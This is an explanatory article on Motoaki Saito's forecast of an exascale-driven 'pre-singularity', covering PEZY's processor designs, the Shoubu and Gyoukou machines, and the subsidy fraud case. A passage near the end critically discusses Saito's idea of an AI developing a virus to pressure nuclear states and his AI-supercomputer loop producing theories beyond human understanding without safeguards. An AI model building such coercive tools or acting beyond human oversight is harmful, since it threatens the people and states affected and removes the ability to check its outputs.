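# Motoaki Saito's forecast of a "pre-singularity" driven by exascale supercomputing

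## Who Motoaki Saito is and what the book forecast

Motoaki Saito (齊藤元章, born 1968) is a Japanese physician and entrepreneur who founded PEZY Computing, a Tokyo company that designs processors for supercomputers. In his 2015 book *エクサスケールの衝撃* ("The Impact of Exascale"), he forecast that the next generation of supercomputers, about a hundred times as fast as Japan's K computer, would deeply change society. He called this change the "pre-singularity" and predicted that machine intelligence beyond the human level would follow it. He expected the new machines around 2020 and the pre-singularity about ten years later. In 2016 he moved both dates earlier.

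Saito's own companies were building the kind of machine his forecast depended on, partly with public money, so the dates he gave have to be read both as predictions and as a founder's development targets. In December 2017, prosecutors arrested him on charges of defrauding the state agency that paid the subsidies.

### From radiology to supercomputers

Saito came to computing through medicine. Before PEZY he ran TeraRecon, a company that sold systems for processing and viewing hospital scans. In his conference slides, *Innovating the Medical Industry through Technology Advancement*, Saito describes himself in the third person as a "visionary radiologist" with an engineering background who founded the company in 1997, after three years of basic research in Tokyo. Turning a scan into a three-dimensional picture that a doctor can rotate on a screen takes a lot of arithmetic, and TeraRecon designed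 its own processors for this. By the time of the talk, it employed more than 260 people in Silicon Valley, Boston and Tokyo.

Those slides already contain an early form of the forecast. Saito drew the company's history as a circle. A doctor thinks of a new use for scans that needs more processing power than existing chips offer, so the company builds a processor and then the hardware around it. The finished system leads to larger ideas, which require another processor. Saito wrote that having enormous processing power "eliminated the technical limit of the imagination", an idea the book extends far beyond hospitals.

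Saito also suggested that doctors could help more people by moving into engineering. Japan certifies more than 6,000 new doctors a year, and each will treat some thousands of patients in a career, but he thought a doctor who became an engineer might help millions or even billions. This unusual reason for leaving the clinic partly explains why a radiologist wrote about fusion reactors and food supply.

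Repeated budget cuts led Saito to move from medical devices to working only on processors. In *民間ベンチャー企業による、小規模スーパーコンピュータ開発の取り組み* (2015), slides on building small supercomputers in a private start-up, he counts thirteen large chip designs by PEZY's two founders over twenty years, eleven of them before PEZY existed. The work slowed after 2005. Medicine has a reputation as a steady business, but whenever profits fell, processor development was the first thing to lose its funding. This happened three times. Saito concluded that he needed a company that only developed processors, and he wanted it to produce a new generation every two years regardless of business conditions.

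PEZY Computing opened in January 2010. Its name combines peta, exa, zetta and yotta, the prefixes for increasingly large numbers, according to Tech Wire Asia. Two sister companies supplied the other parts of a supercomputer. UltraMemory, founded in November 2013, worked on stacked memory chips, and ExaScaler, founded in April 2014, worked on cooling systems that submerge the circuit boards in liquid. All three companies were tiny. PEZY had 11 employees in early 2015 and 24 by mid-2016. Saito did not consider their size a handicap. He kept at hand a copy of Ben Rich's history of the Skunk Works, the secretive Lockheed unit that developed advanced military aircraft, and had been astonished that teams of about ten people did the main design work there.

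Saito added artificial intelligence to the plan late. In *進化し続ける液浸冷却スパコン「Shoubu（菖蒲）」の現在と将来構想* (2016), a June talk on the group's Shoubu supercomputer, he noted in a parenthesis that the same technology could be used for AI engines and general-purpose AI. That month he founded another company, Deep Insights, to build an AI engine. PEZY outlived the fraud case, and Hatta, Tsunoda and colleagues (2025) presented the fourth generation of its main processor line in *PEZY-SC4s*.

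### Exascale, the singularity and the pre-singularity

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and an exascale machine reaches at least one exaFLOPS, or 10^18. The K computer, which the research institute RIKEN ran in Kobe, reached about 10 petaFLOPS, so exascale meant a hundredfold increase in speed.

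In *日本独自技術によりプレ・シンギュラリティ、シンギュラリティ実現を目指す、研究開発型ベンチャー企業群の取り組み* (2017), slides for a symposium that March, Saito said the gain would cut a hundred-year calculation to one year. He cared more that researchers could attempt calculations a hundred times as complex, remarking that a mouse's brain would be no more intelligent if it ran a hundred times faster.

Saito took the word "singularity" from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. As Matsuda (2012) explains in *技術的特異点*, Kurzweil extends this repeated doubling from chips to technology in general. He therefore expects that by mid-century computers will have augmented human intelligence to more than a trillion times that of all humanity today. He dates the singularity, when computers surpass humankind, to around 2045.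 Matsuda (2014), in *2045年問題*, summarises the claim that the course of history becomes unpredictable after that point.

Kurzweil's argument relies heavily on hardware, and Saito's book adopted the same emphasis. Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI systems are evolving faster than exponentially"), object that an argument based on chip density leaves out the programs that run on the chips, but they do not argue for a later date.

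Saito added an earlier turning point, which he called both 前特異点 ("pre-singularity") and 社会的特異点 ("social singularity"). The second term is more informative. *シンギュラリティ(技術的特異点)とは*, an explainer by IoTBiz's editors, says that the singularity concerns artificial intelligence, while the pre-singularity concerns human society. A company website carries little authority alone, but Saito's own material agrees with it. His 2017 slides set the term beside a list of "grand challenges" that he credits to China's thirteenth five-year plan: energy, food, military security, medicine, and pollution and natural disasters. These are all conditions of human life, and the list includes no measure of machine intelligence.

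Whether the singularity has arrived depends on how machines compare with people, while the test of the pre-singularity is electricity bills, harvests, and whether anybody still has to work for a living. An AI system could outperform every human expert without fulfilling the pre-singularity, if most people went on paying for power and food as before. A cheap fusion reactor that human engineers had designed by simulation would count towards it, even if no machine came near human intelligence. Unlike reaching an exaFLOPS, the pre-singularity has no clear threshold, because a society can be half transformed, or transformed in medicine but unchanged in housing.

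### The book and its successors

PHP研究所 (PHP Institute) published the book. It is often cited as a 2014 work, but the National Diet Library dates it to January 2015. It is 587 pages long and also has an English title, *The Singular Impact of Exa-Scale Computing on Us*. According to the subtitle, next-generation supercomputers will open the door to "a magnificent new world". In its blurb, PHP advertised free energy, a society in which nobody needs to work, and human beings who do not age. Supercomputer specialists would hardly need such a pitch, so PHP seems to have had the general public in mind, despite the book's length. When Kentaro Watanabe interviewed Saito about the book in 2016, he described it as centred on hardware. Saito agreed that hardware mattered and admitted that he had had AI somewhat in mind while writing but had never expected it to advance so quickly.

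*プレ・シンギュラリティ* (2017), published two years later, is a retitled abridgement of the same book. It has 254 pages and was priced at 1,300 yen, and the library lists its audience as general readers. The new title drops "exascale", and the new subtitle describes a social singularity approaching by way of "artificial intelligence and supercomputers", with artificial intelligence now first. Because the text consists of extracts, its publication in 2017 does not show that Saito had made the case afresh by then.

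Saito wrote the third book, a new work, with Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University. *人工知能は資本主義を終焉させるか* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Capitalism to an End?") came out in November 2017, a few weeks before the arrest. In 205 pages, the two discuss which economic policies and social institutions an "AI society" might bring. The library files the book under economics, artificial intelligence and the information society, but not under supercomputers, which was a subject heading for the abridgement ten months earlier.

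### The dates and how they moved

Most of what is known about the revised timetable comes from Watanabe's interview. Its text survives in ゴマボンSHOP's *The future of technology* (2021), a shopping blog's repost of two articles about Saito. The repost gives no original date, but Saito says the first gravitational-wave detections were announced "this year", which places the interview in 2016. The book's dates in the table below come from Watanabe's summary of the book. Saito accepted the summary, then explained why he now thought the dates were outdated.

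| Event | The book | The 2016 interview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exascale supercomputer | around 2020 | during 2018 | about 2 years earlier |
| AI engine 1,000 times faster than those of 2016 | – | during 2018 | new |
| AI begins proposing hypotheses for a supercomputer to test | not foreseen | 2019 | new |
| Pre-singularity | about ten years after exascale, so around 2030 | 2025 | about 5 years earlier |
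| Singularity | 2045 (Kurzweil's date, used in the interview for comparison) | 2030 | 15 years earlier |

Saito gave several reasons. He said China was preparing to start up three different exascale systems between 2019 and 2020. AI had progressed faster than he had assumed, and his new company expected to finish its much faster AI engine in 2018. Connecting that engine to an exascale supercomputer would then allow a loop in which the AI proposed many hypotheses and the supercomputer tested them by simulation. Saito said he had not thought of this loop when he wrote the book.

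Most of the revision depends on the loop, since exascale machines moved by only two years. The gap between the pre-singularity and the singularity shrank from fifteen years in the older scheme, which ended with Kurzweil's date, to five in the new one. Faster delivery of hardware cannot explain a cut of that size. The shorter gap requires machines to take over discovery soon after 2019 and do it far better than people. The timetable is also slightly inconsistent. Saito said that the step from exascale to the pre-singularity would probably take less than five years, which from 2018 would mean 2023 at the latest, but he named 2025.

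Saito was more confident about some dates than others. He claimed only "a considerable possibility" that the pre-singularity would arrive in 2025, provided that public understanding kept pace, spreading upward from ordinary people and downward from the top of government. The pre-singularity therefore depended partly on politics. He said more simply that he thought the singularity would happen in 2030, although it depended on the pre-singularity.

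The second article that ゴマボンSHOP reposted gives a later date for the next-generation supercomputer, 2020 at the latest, but the same date for the singularity, which Saito expects around 2030 instead of 2045. This article is also undated, but it credits Shoubu with three consecutive first places on the Green500, the ranking of supercomputers by speed per watt, so it almost certainly dates from mid-2016 or later. The published exascale date therefore still varied somewhat around the time Saito was revising it.

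The 2018 date was the boldest of the dates at the time. China's exascale machines were not due until 2019, so another group would have to be first. In his slides of March 2017, Saito called more than one exaFLOPS "technically" possible within 2018 and said his group aimed to run the world's first such machine. The Japanese government's successor to the K computer was then due in 2022.

But Saito's hardware was still far from exascale. In June 2016 he reported that Shoubu had just exceeded one petaFLOPS, a thousandth of exascale, for the first time, after a year of work to make the whole system run stably. He was aiming for 15 to 20 billion operations a second per watt in the next generation. At that efficiency, an exaFLOPS would draw between 50 and 67 megawatts, roughly the output of a small power station. "Technically possible" may have been a fair description of the chip designs, but completing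 a working machine by that date also depended on money, a site and electricity.

Saito's revised dates did not fully replace the old ones. IoTBiz's editors credit him with predicting a pre-singularity "around 2030", which is the book's date and five years later than the one he gave Watanabe. By December 2026, the date he gave Watanabe had passed, and the book's was still about four years away.

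## How faster computers were supposed to transform society and lead to superintelligence

Saito assumed that each step in his timetable would bring about the next. Exascale computers would simulate whole systems that earlier machines could handle only in parts. The simulations would yield working designs, above all for a fusion reactor, and the reactor would make energy almost free. Food, clothing and housing would then become free too, so nobody would have to work for a living. Medicine would meanwhile end ageing. In 2016 he added a loop between AI and supercomputers, which became his main route to superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level in practically every field.

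### Simulating a whole reactor

A fusion reactor would generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Its fuel must be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which most designs confine with magnetic fields. To simulate a reactor, engineers divide it into small cells and calculate how conditions in each cell change from one moment to the next. When computing power is limited, they simulate the plasma, the magnets and the walls separately and estimate how each affects the others. In his slides of March 2017, Saito proposed that researchers simulate the entire reactor in detail on the supercomputer and run the simulation repeatedly.

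In the second article that ゴマボンSHOP reposted, Saito says an exascale machine would finish the simulations for a commercial small reactor in a few months. If that means three months, the K computer would have needed 25 years.

Saito's remark about the mouse brain shows why he valued complexity above speed. A mouse with a faster brain would reach the same conclusions sooner, but engineers who simulate more of the reactor can get different results. For example, particles from the plasma knock atoms out of the wall, and those atoms drift into the plasma and cool it. An engineer who simulates the plasma and the wall separately can easily miss this effect.

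In the article, Saito goes further than in his slides and speaks of problems far more than 100 times as complex. A hundredfold increase in speed cannot achieve this alone, and how much it helps depends on the problem. If engineers halve the width of the cells in a simulation, they need eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. A machine 100 times as fast therefore allows cells about a third as wide. The gain is smaller still when a program has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a hundredfold increase in speed allows fewer than seven more choices. Any further gain has to come from better methods, which people (or AI) must invent.

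The simulation also depends on the physics and measurements that go into it. Fast neutrons would bombard a reactor's walls for years, and engineers need tests on real materials to learn how the walls weaken. Without those tests, a faster computer could add detail to the simulation, but its predictions about the walls would still be guesses.

Still, this is the strongest part of the argument, because scientists already used supercomputers this way. Saito's February 2015 slides, *Peta/Exa/Zetta/Yotta … PetaFLOPS and beyond*, list conventional uses for his machines: analysing fusion experiments, searching for new materials, studying proteins and metabolism, designing drugs, and forecasting weather and earthquakes. The last heading covers both AI and cloud computing, and its only entry is "various".

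### From a design to free energy

Saito called the first social effect "energy free", by which he meant freedom from energy problems as well as energy at no cost. He expected the small fusion reactor to reach the market within five to ten years. He also mentioned artificial photosynthesis, which researchers at Osaka City University were studying as a way to turn carbon dioxide into fuel, and heat stores that would return 99% of the energy put into them.

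Even with a finished design for a power station, somebody still has to test the parts, satisfy the regulators, raise the money and build the plant, then repeat the process hundreds of times before the country's electricity supply changes noticeably. A supercomputer can shorten the design work and may prevent expensive mistakes, but most of the remaining work takes place outside the computer.

Cheap fuel does not make electricity free either. Wind turbines and solar panels use no fuel, but customers still pay for the equipment, repairs and grid. For fusion power to cost almost nothing, the reactor would have to cost almost nothing to build. Robots might eventually bring construction costs down that far, but in the article Saito goes directly from the simulation to the commercial product.

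### Food, clothing and housing

These promises all depend on the promised free energy. Japan already had plant factories, which grow crops indoors under artificial light, but they mostly produced lettuce and earned too little to spread on a large scale. Saito blamed the electricity bill, because LED lamps use a lot of power and cooling them takes more. He argued that with free energy the factories could also grow grain, fruit and germ-free animal feed, and that the same sites could then produce meat and fish.

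He was right that electricity is the obstacle for grain. A kilogram of wheat contains about four kilowatt-hours of food energy, and crops store only a few per cent of the light that reaches them, so growing that kilogram under lamps takes roughly 100 kilowatt-hours or more. Lettuce needs far less light per kilogram because it is nearly all water. But wheat sells on world markets for a few tens of US cents a kilogram. To match that price, a plant factory would need electricity at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and it would still have to pay for the building, the lamps and the staff. Even a tenth of today's electricity price would be too high, so the food promise fails unless energy becomes nearly free.

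Saito expected plant factories to supply cotton and silk for clothing at no cost. He expected synthetic fibre to be free too, because a world that no longer burned oil would have plenty left to make it from. But free fibre would eliminate only the cost of the raw material, not the cost of weaving, sewing and delivering a shirt.

Saito based his case for free housing on the supply of land. He said that flat land makes up 17% of Japan, with housing on 5% of the country and farms on 12%. If high-rise plant factories replaced the farms, the whole 17% could go to housing, more than three times the present area. Land prices would then fall, and many plots outside the best locations would be free.

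Free land alone would not make housing free, however, and location matters more than this calculation allows. Japan already has millions of empty homes, many of them where land is extremely cheap, while people keep paying high rents in Tokyo to be near their jobs. Saito's scheme suggests an answer, since people who do not need to work can live anywhere. But free housing and the end of work would then depend on each other. They could perhaps develop together gradually, but neither can start the other.

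### An end to ageing

Saito's word for this promise is 不老, "not growing old", which one heading in the English text of ゴマボンSHOP's repost overstates as "immortality". As a physician, he was more familiar with this subject. Biologists had learned to read genes, and he expected exascale machines to let them analyse proteins next and then metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that keeps a body alive.

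Saito's evidence that ageing might be avoidable was a single patient, a woman who at 20 still had the body of an eighteen-month-old. He said she had no genetic or congenital abnormality and that a next-generation supercomputer could find out why she had not aged.

The case supports a much weaker conclusion than the one Saito drew. The woman's body failed to develop, which is different from an adult body developing normally and then not wearing out. Her cells may have aged while her size stayed the same. One patient also gives researchers very little data, however fast their computer is. Even if a simulation suggested a drug against ageing, doctors would have to give it to people and wait, probably for decades, to find out whether it worked. That delay alone makes it hard to fit an end to ageing into the pre-singularity, which Saito expected within about ten years.

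### An end to work and money

Saito argued that once food, clothing and housing are free, nobody will need to work to eat. He called this condition 不労 (*furō*), "not working", which is pronounced the same as his word for not growing old. People would have no use for money, so it would "inevitably" disappear. Global economic competition would disappear with it, as would wars and terrorism over money and resources.

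This is also Saito's answer to the question of who gets the benefits. If everything people need is free, nobody has to decide how to divide it. But somebody owns the reactors, the plant factories and the supercomputers, and a company that controls the supply of a good can charge a high price for it even if it costs almost nothing to produce. Some goods also stay scarce. Saito himself made an exception for land in the best locations, and a society needs some way to decide who gets that land, which is usually money.

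Saito's co-author Tomohiro Inoue takes the problem of distribution more seriously. In his 2026 slides on the future of work, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, Inoue goes over the argument of his 2016 book on AI and the economy. He had expected general-purpose AI around 2030 and thought explosive growth possible, but he also expected severe unemployment. People who lose their wages buy less, so demand may fail to keep up with supply, and the economy could fall into a deep deflationary slump just as it becomes able to produce more than ever. He proposes a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Yutaka Yasui's 2024 bilingual essay on the "benefit state" starts from a similar worry, that new high-technology industries no longer need workers.

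Inoue and Saito agree that machines could produce abundance, but Saito expects money to become pointless, while Inoue's basic income would keep money and give everyone some of it. Inoue's version is easier to believe for the transition, when some goods are already cheap, others are not, and many people have lost their wages. Saito describes no equivalent for those years.

### The hypothesis and verification loop

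So far, human researchers choose the problems and the computer does the calculating. In the loop that Saito described to Kentaro Watanabe in 2016, machines would also choose the problems. He started from AI's existing ability to find patterns. It had beaten people at Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and had diagnosed illnesses that doctors had missed. He thought an AI engine about 1,000 times as fast could extract patterns from an enormous range of natural and social events. Comparing those patterns would reveal regularities that nobody had noticed, each of which would be a hypothesis.

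Saito saw testing hypotheses as the bottleneck. His example was gravitational waves, ripples in space that physicists had predicted a century before detectors first registered them in 2015. He expected AI to propose huge numbers of hypotheses, many of them too complicated for people to understand, of which perhaps only one in 100 or one in 10,000 would survive testing. Nobody could build a large experiment for each, but an exascale computer could simulate the experiments, and Saito said the simulations would be more accurate than real experiments. The tests would reject or correct most of the hypotheses, the AI would propose more, and repeating this process would eventually verify even a unified field theory, a single theory of all four forces of nature.

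The 2017 slides add a third machine and call the three together the "strongest" new foundation for science and technology. The AI engine proposes hypotheses, the supercomputer verifies them, and a "quantum neural network" handles combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best of many possible combinations. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. A hundred yes-or-no choices allow about 10^30 combinations, and a computer that checked 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Saito probably meant the network to be an optical machine of a kind then under development in Japan, in which pulses of light influence one another until they settle into a good combination, though not always the best one. The diagram gives each machine a job but does not explain how a hypothesis would pass from one to another.

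By Saito's figures, if one hypothesis in 10,000 survives and the loop is to confirm one a day, each test can use the whole exascale machine for less than nine seconds. A test as large as his reactor simulation would take months, so even if one hypothesis in 100 survived, the machine would run for decades before confirming one. The loop therefore suits small problems that a computer can check quickly. Whole-system simulations, the original reason for building an exascale machine, would be practical in the loop only if the AI became good enough at choosing hypotheses that far fewer of them failed.

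A deeper problem with using a simulation to test a law of nature is that it only calculates what follows from the laws programmed into it. If the law in question is among them, the result will agree with it whether or not nature does, and if it is missing, the simulation cannot show its effects. Physicists had simulated colliding black holes and the gravitational waves they should produce years before 2015, but Saito still said that the theory was not complete until a detector had picked up a real wave. By his own standard, a virtual experiment could not have settled the matter. Such an experiment is more accurate only in the sense that it is free of noise and faulty equipment.

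The loop makes much more sense where scientists already know the laws and the difficulty is the number of possibilities. An AI could propose thousands of shapes for a turbine blade, and a supercomputer could calculate the airflow around each one. They could test chip layouts and many materials in the same way. Such discoveries could be very valuable and would directly serve the pre-singularity. A unified field theory is a poor example of what the loop could do, because physicists would still need observations to tell which theory was right.

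### Superintelligence and human control

Saito also argued from history that change would speed up until it reached the singularity. He listed farming about 15,000 years ago, science 600 years ago, the Industrial Revolution 300 years ago, the computer 70 years ago and the internet 30 years ago. He said revolutions on this scale would soon come every few years, then continuously, and finally all at once. The list is weak evidence for this because it leaves out printing and electricity, and a different choice of events would give a different curve. Even by his own dates, the internet came 40 years after the computer, and the list has no new entry in the 30 years since.

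Saito's better argument was that supercomputers help to build their successors. In his 2017 slides, he argued that as Moore's law ends and designs become more complicated, engineers will need the next generation of supercomputers to develop the one after it. Each machine would then help to create a better one, which is how many people imagine a runaway growth of intelligence. But by his own account, engineers need the extra computing power because the work is getting harder, so it may only keep progress at its old pace. Progress would speed up only if each generation helped more than the difficulty grew.

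Saito was also considering a machine modelled on the brain, with 100 billion processing cores and 100 trillion connections, to match the numbers of neurons and synapses in the human cerebrum. That is as many cores as in roughly 100 million of his group's 2014 chips, which had 1,024 cores each, although the machine's cores could have been much simpler. In June 2016, Saito reported that researchers had already taken a modest step in this direction by running a model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, on 1,024 of Shoubu's chips.

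The mouse brain objection applies here too. If speed does not produce intelligence, it is unclear why the right number of parts should, unless somebody also knows how to organise them. Saito's ally Takuya Matsuda, the Kobe University physicist who popularised the idea of a singularity in 2045, saw this gap. In September 2015 he told a Tokyo audience of more than 600 that Saito would build the hardware, and said he wanted young people to write the "master algorithms". The English version of Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report on the event in an advertising company's magazine, attributes these words to Saito, but they refer to "Mr. Saito" in the third person and come from the account of Matsuda's talk. This plan left the hardest part of superintelligence to people who had not yet started on it. Deep Insights did not fill the gap, because it too was designing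 hardware.

Saito said little about danger. When he told Watanabe that the loop would verify hypotheses far beyond human understanding, Watanabe laughed and said this might be frightening. Saito did not address this and went on to say when his AI engine would be ready. He did not explain how people could judge a theory they could not follow, or who would stop the loop if it produced something harmful. In his 2017 slides, he promised theories that humans "could never construct" and mentioned no safeguards.

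Saito suggested that AI might develop a virus, apparently a computer virus, that made it risky to own a large nuclear arsenal, and that countries would then give up their weapons. He saw this possibility as a benefit, but it is a dangerous one. Whoever had the virus first would hold power over every nuclear state, and those states might well react before it was ready. The idea also fits badly with his hope that rivalry would fade, especially as he said in the same article that supercomputers would become a measure of national power. Matsuda was blunter about the rivalry in his 2015 talk. He said that countries that reached the singularity would gain immense power and the rest would sink to the level of developing nations, so Japan should get there first. A country in such a race has good reason to cut short its safety checks.

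Saito was concerned with how people would live afterwards. He said a society without work, money or old age would need entirely new values, a new sense of dignity and new social foundations, but he left open what these might be. Some of his promises would also make others harder to keep. If people stop ageing and go on having children, for instance, the population grows and the free land runs out. Japanese researchers were already discussing how to control AI at the time. Dentsu-ho's second report on the 2015 event opens with a talk by Yuji Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, on the risks and safety of human-like AI.

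## The supercomputers, the public money and the fraud case

Saito's forecast depended on an exascale machine that was affordable to run, and the main obstacle was electricity. In 2015 the world's most efficient supercomputer performed about 7 billion operations a second per watt. At that rate, a one-exaFLOPS machine would draw more than 140 megawatts. Saito's companies tried to reduce the power needed by redesigning the processor, memory and cooling together.

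### How the design saved power

A desktop processor has a few large cores, each of which uses a lot of power to stay busy. Each core guesses which instructions will come next, starts on them early and discards the results if it guessed wrong. PEZY left out the hardware for this and fitted many more cores on the chip. The PEZY-SC of 2014 has 1,024 small cores, each holding eight threads, or separate streams of instructions. *PEZY-SC3*, a paper by Hatta, Tsunoda and colleagues on the third generation, explains how the cores manage without guessing. Each core runs four threads in rotation, so it knows a thread's next instruction by the time that thread's turn comes. The other four threads stand by, and the program can switch to one of them when an active thread has to wait for data.

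On a graphics chip, groups of threads usually carry out the same instruction together. Each thread on a PEZY chip can run its own instructions, which helps when different parts of a problem behave differently. But the simple cores make more work for programmers because they do not automatically keep their copies of shared data consistent. The program has to specify when the cores write changes back and when they wait for one another.

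Memory also uses a lot of power, because fetching a number from a distant chip can take more energy than calculating with it. The group planned to stack memory chips beside the processor and connect them through magnetic fields. A changing current in a tiny coil on one chip would produce a signal in a coil on the next. Other makers of stacked memory run metal connections through holes in the silicon. In his March 2017 slides, Saito called the wireless link "ultra energy-efficient" and credited a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) programme with developing it. *ZettaScaler*, an account of the machines by Torii and Ishikawa, engineers at ExaScaler and PEZY, projects that four memory stacks would supply the second-generation chip, the PEZY-SC2, with about 2 terabytes a second, enough to fetch one byte for every two calculations.

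ExaScaler cooled whole circuit boards by submerging them in a fluorocarbon liquid that does not conduct electricity. A pump moves the warm liquid through a heat exchanger, and a chiller outside the building removes the heat. The boards need no fans, and cooler chips leak less current. Immersion also let ExaScaler pack the boards about three times as densely as in an air-cooled server. For the second generation, the engineers raised the supply voltage on the boards to 48 volts. Delivering the same power then requires less current, so less power is lost as heat on the way to the chips.

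### Shoubu and Gyoukou

In mid-2015 the group's machines took the top three places on the Green500, led by Shoubu at RIKEN. ExaScaler had developed Shoubu's system in four months. By November, only Shoubu was still near the top. The Green500 covers only machines fast enough for the TOP500, the ranking by speed, and China's entries on that list had jumped from 37 to 109. According to Saito's June 2016 slides, two of the group's small machines fell below the new cut-off, and a third missed the deadline by three days.

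Shoubu kept its first place on the Green500 despite a serious fault. Its power supplies shut down during large calculations, even below full load, so the complete machine could not finish one. In May 2016 the group completed a refit that replaced nearly all the hardware and doubled the power system. This made Shoubu far more stable, but cables covered the tops of the tanks and made maintenance harder. Shoubu's first year shows that a machine can score very well in a Green500 benchmark run before scientists can rely on it for their largest jobs.

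Saito expected the first PEZY-SC2 chips in February 2017. He wrote that a machine using them might make the June 2017 rankings if everyone again worked as though their lives depended on it. The group placed 69th in those rankings with part of a machine called Gyoukou ("dawn light") at the Yokohama site of JAMSTEC, Japan's marine and earth science agency.

By November, Gyoukou had 10,000 PEZY-SC2 chips. It reached 19.14 petaFLOPS on 1,350 kilowatts, almost twice the K computer's speed using about a tenth of the power. It ranked fourth on the TOP500 and fifth on the Green500, where smaller PEZY machines took the top three places. The companies behind it had fewer than 100 employees between them in early 2017.

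Gyoukou was still a long way from exascale. If performance and power scaled in proportion, reaching one exaFLOPS would take about 52 Gyoukous, with more than half a million processors, and draw about 70 megawatts. At ¥15 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost roughly ¥9 billion a year. The real figures would probably be higher, because a larger machine needs a larger network and spends more time moving data between its parts. Gyoukou's engineers had already lowered the chips' clock speed from the planned 1 gigahertz to 0.7, a common way to save power that also makes the chips slower.

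Gyoukou also lacked the wireless memory. It used ordinary memory modules, and Hatta and colleagues list the PEZY-SC2's memory speed as 102 gigabytes a second, about a twentieth of the planned figure. To run at full speed, the chip had to perform about 40 calculations for every byte it fetched, instead of the planned two. This matters little on the TOP500 benchmark, a huge set of linear equations in which the computer uses each number many times. Many scientific simulations use each number only a few times before fetching the next, and on those most of Gyoukou's cores would have been idle. Saito wanted exascale computers mainly to simulate whole systems such as fusion reactors, so Gyoukou's fourth place probably overstates its progress towards that goal.

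### Saito's case for public money

Saito used China's growth in supercomputing to argue that Japan should invest more. In his 2017 slides he counted each country's machines on the TOP500 list. In June 2015 Japan had 40 and China 37. By November 2016 China had 171, level with the United States, and Japan had fallen to 27. Saito predicted that China would have more than 200 by June 2017, exceeding the United States, Europe and Japan combined, and more than 300 by June 2018. China's count did grow, but more slowly than he predicted, and was 206 in June 2018.

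The number of machines is also a poor measure of scientific strength. The TOP500 includes any sufficiently fast computer whose owner submits a result, and internet and telecommunications companies ran many of the Chinese ones. China's plans for several exascale systems were better evidence for Saito, because he hoped to beat those machines.

He told the monthly magazine *Seiron* that he wanted to finish a next-generation supercomputer two years ahead of other countries. The Japan Times (2017) quotes him as saying that this would take about ¥30 billion and that "we have to think about how to finance it". The sum was modest compared with the cost of Fugaku, the K computer's official successor, which was about ¥130 billion, most of it public money.

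Whether a two-year lead would have been worth ¥30 billion depends on the rest of his forecast. The lead could grow if the first exascale machine helped its owner build the next one and automate science. If it was only a very good research instrument, Japan would have lost little by waiting for other countries to solve the hardest problems and then buying or building a cheaper one.

The state was already paying for much of the work. The Japan Times (2018) reported that PEZY and two of Saito's other companies were due to receive about ¥3.5 billion in subsidies and ¥6 billion in interest-free loans. The subsidies came from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state body that funds industrial research, and the loans from JST. PEZY's own capital was about ¥940 million. By March 2017 the group had built six immersion-cooled supercomputers, of which it had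 lent five to national research institutes and kept one for development. The lent machines could prove the technology and win rankings, but they brought in less money than sales would have.

### The fraud case

On 5 December 2017, Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito and Daisuke Suzuki, another PEZY executive, on suspicion of inflating PEZY's development expenses to obtain ¥431 million in NEDO subsidies. In January 2018, prosecutors served new warrants over another ¥191 million.

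In July 2018, the Tokyo District Court sentenced Suzuki to three years in prison, suspended for four years, so he would normally avoid prison if he committed no further crime in that time. The Japan Times reported that the court found Suzuki and Saito had colluded in sending NEDO a false report. They had padded the costs with false bills and delivery slips involving business partners and affiliates that did not exist. NEDO had paid about ¥653 million on this basis in March and April 2014, slightly more than the two sums in the arrest warrants combined.

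Judge Shinichiro Nakajima called the conduct "highly malicious" and said the case had damaged public confidence in state support for industry. He accepted that Suzuki had not played the leading role, and said that Saito had given the instructions to pad the costs. The ruling established the fraud and Suzuki's guilt, but it was not a verdict on Saito, who was still on trial at the time.

The evidence for the tax allegations was much weaker. In January 2018, unnamed sources told the press that PEZY might have evaded several hundred million yen in corporate tax by overstating what it paid its affiliates. Prosecutors and tax officials were still tracing the money at the time.

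NEDO made the disputed payments months before PEZY released the PEZY-SC in August 2014 and more than three years before Gyoukou reached fourth place. The court's findings concerned what PEZY told NEDO about its costs. They are a reason to distrust the group's accounts of what the technology cost to develop, but not to doubt the speeds its machines later achieved.

### The loss of Gyoukou

On 13 April 2018, ExaScaler announced that JAMSTEC had ended its contract. ExaScaler had to remove Gyoukou as soon as possible and reinstall the previous system. Japan lost the machine about five months after it became the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer. WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges* reported that ExaScaler hoped to restart Gyoukou elsewhere that year but had no confirmed site.

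JST also withdrew its ¥6 billion for the wireless memory and required ExaScaler to return the ¥5.2 billion it had received. JST cited doubts about whether the memory link would be put to use, but gave few details. The fraud case may have influenced the decision, but the doubts were reasonable because Gyoukou had gone into service without the link. ExaScaler said it would continue to develop the link, but PEZY's next processor, the PEZY-SC3, used HBM2, a standard type of stacked memory with wired connections.

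### The roadmap and what PEZY delivered

Saito's March 2017 slides described two generations of processor to follow the PEZY-SC2. In the table below, a teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations a second, and a gigaFLOPS is 10^9. The planned release date for the PEZY-SC3 comes from *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud* (Feldman, 2017), a news report on the TOP500 website.

| | Plan in 2017 | Outcome |
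|---|---|---|
| Group's fastest machine in 2017 | 100 petaFLOPS "technically" possible | 19.14 petaFLOPS |
| Exascale machine | over 1 exaFLOPS "technically" possible in 2018 | not built |
| PEZY-SC2 memory speed | 2.1 terabytes a second | 0.1 terabytes a second |
| PEZY-SC3 release | 2018 | April 2021 |
| PEZY-SC3 processor | about 8,000 cores, 21.8 teraFLOPS | 4,096 cores, 19.7 teraFLOPS |
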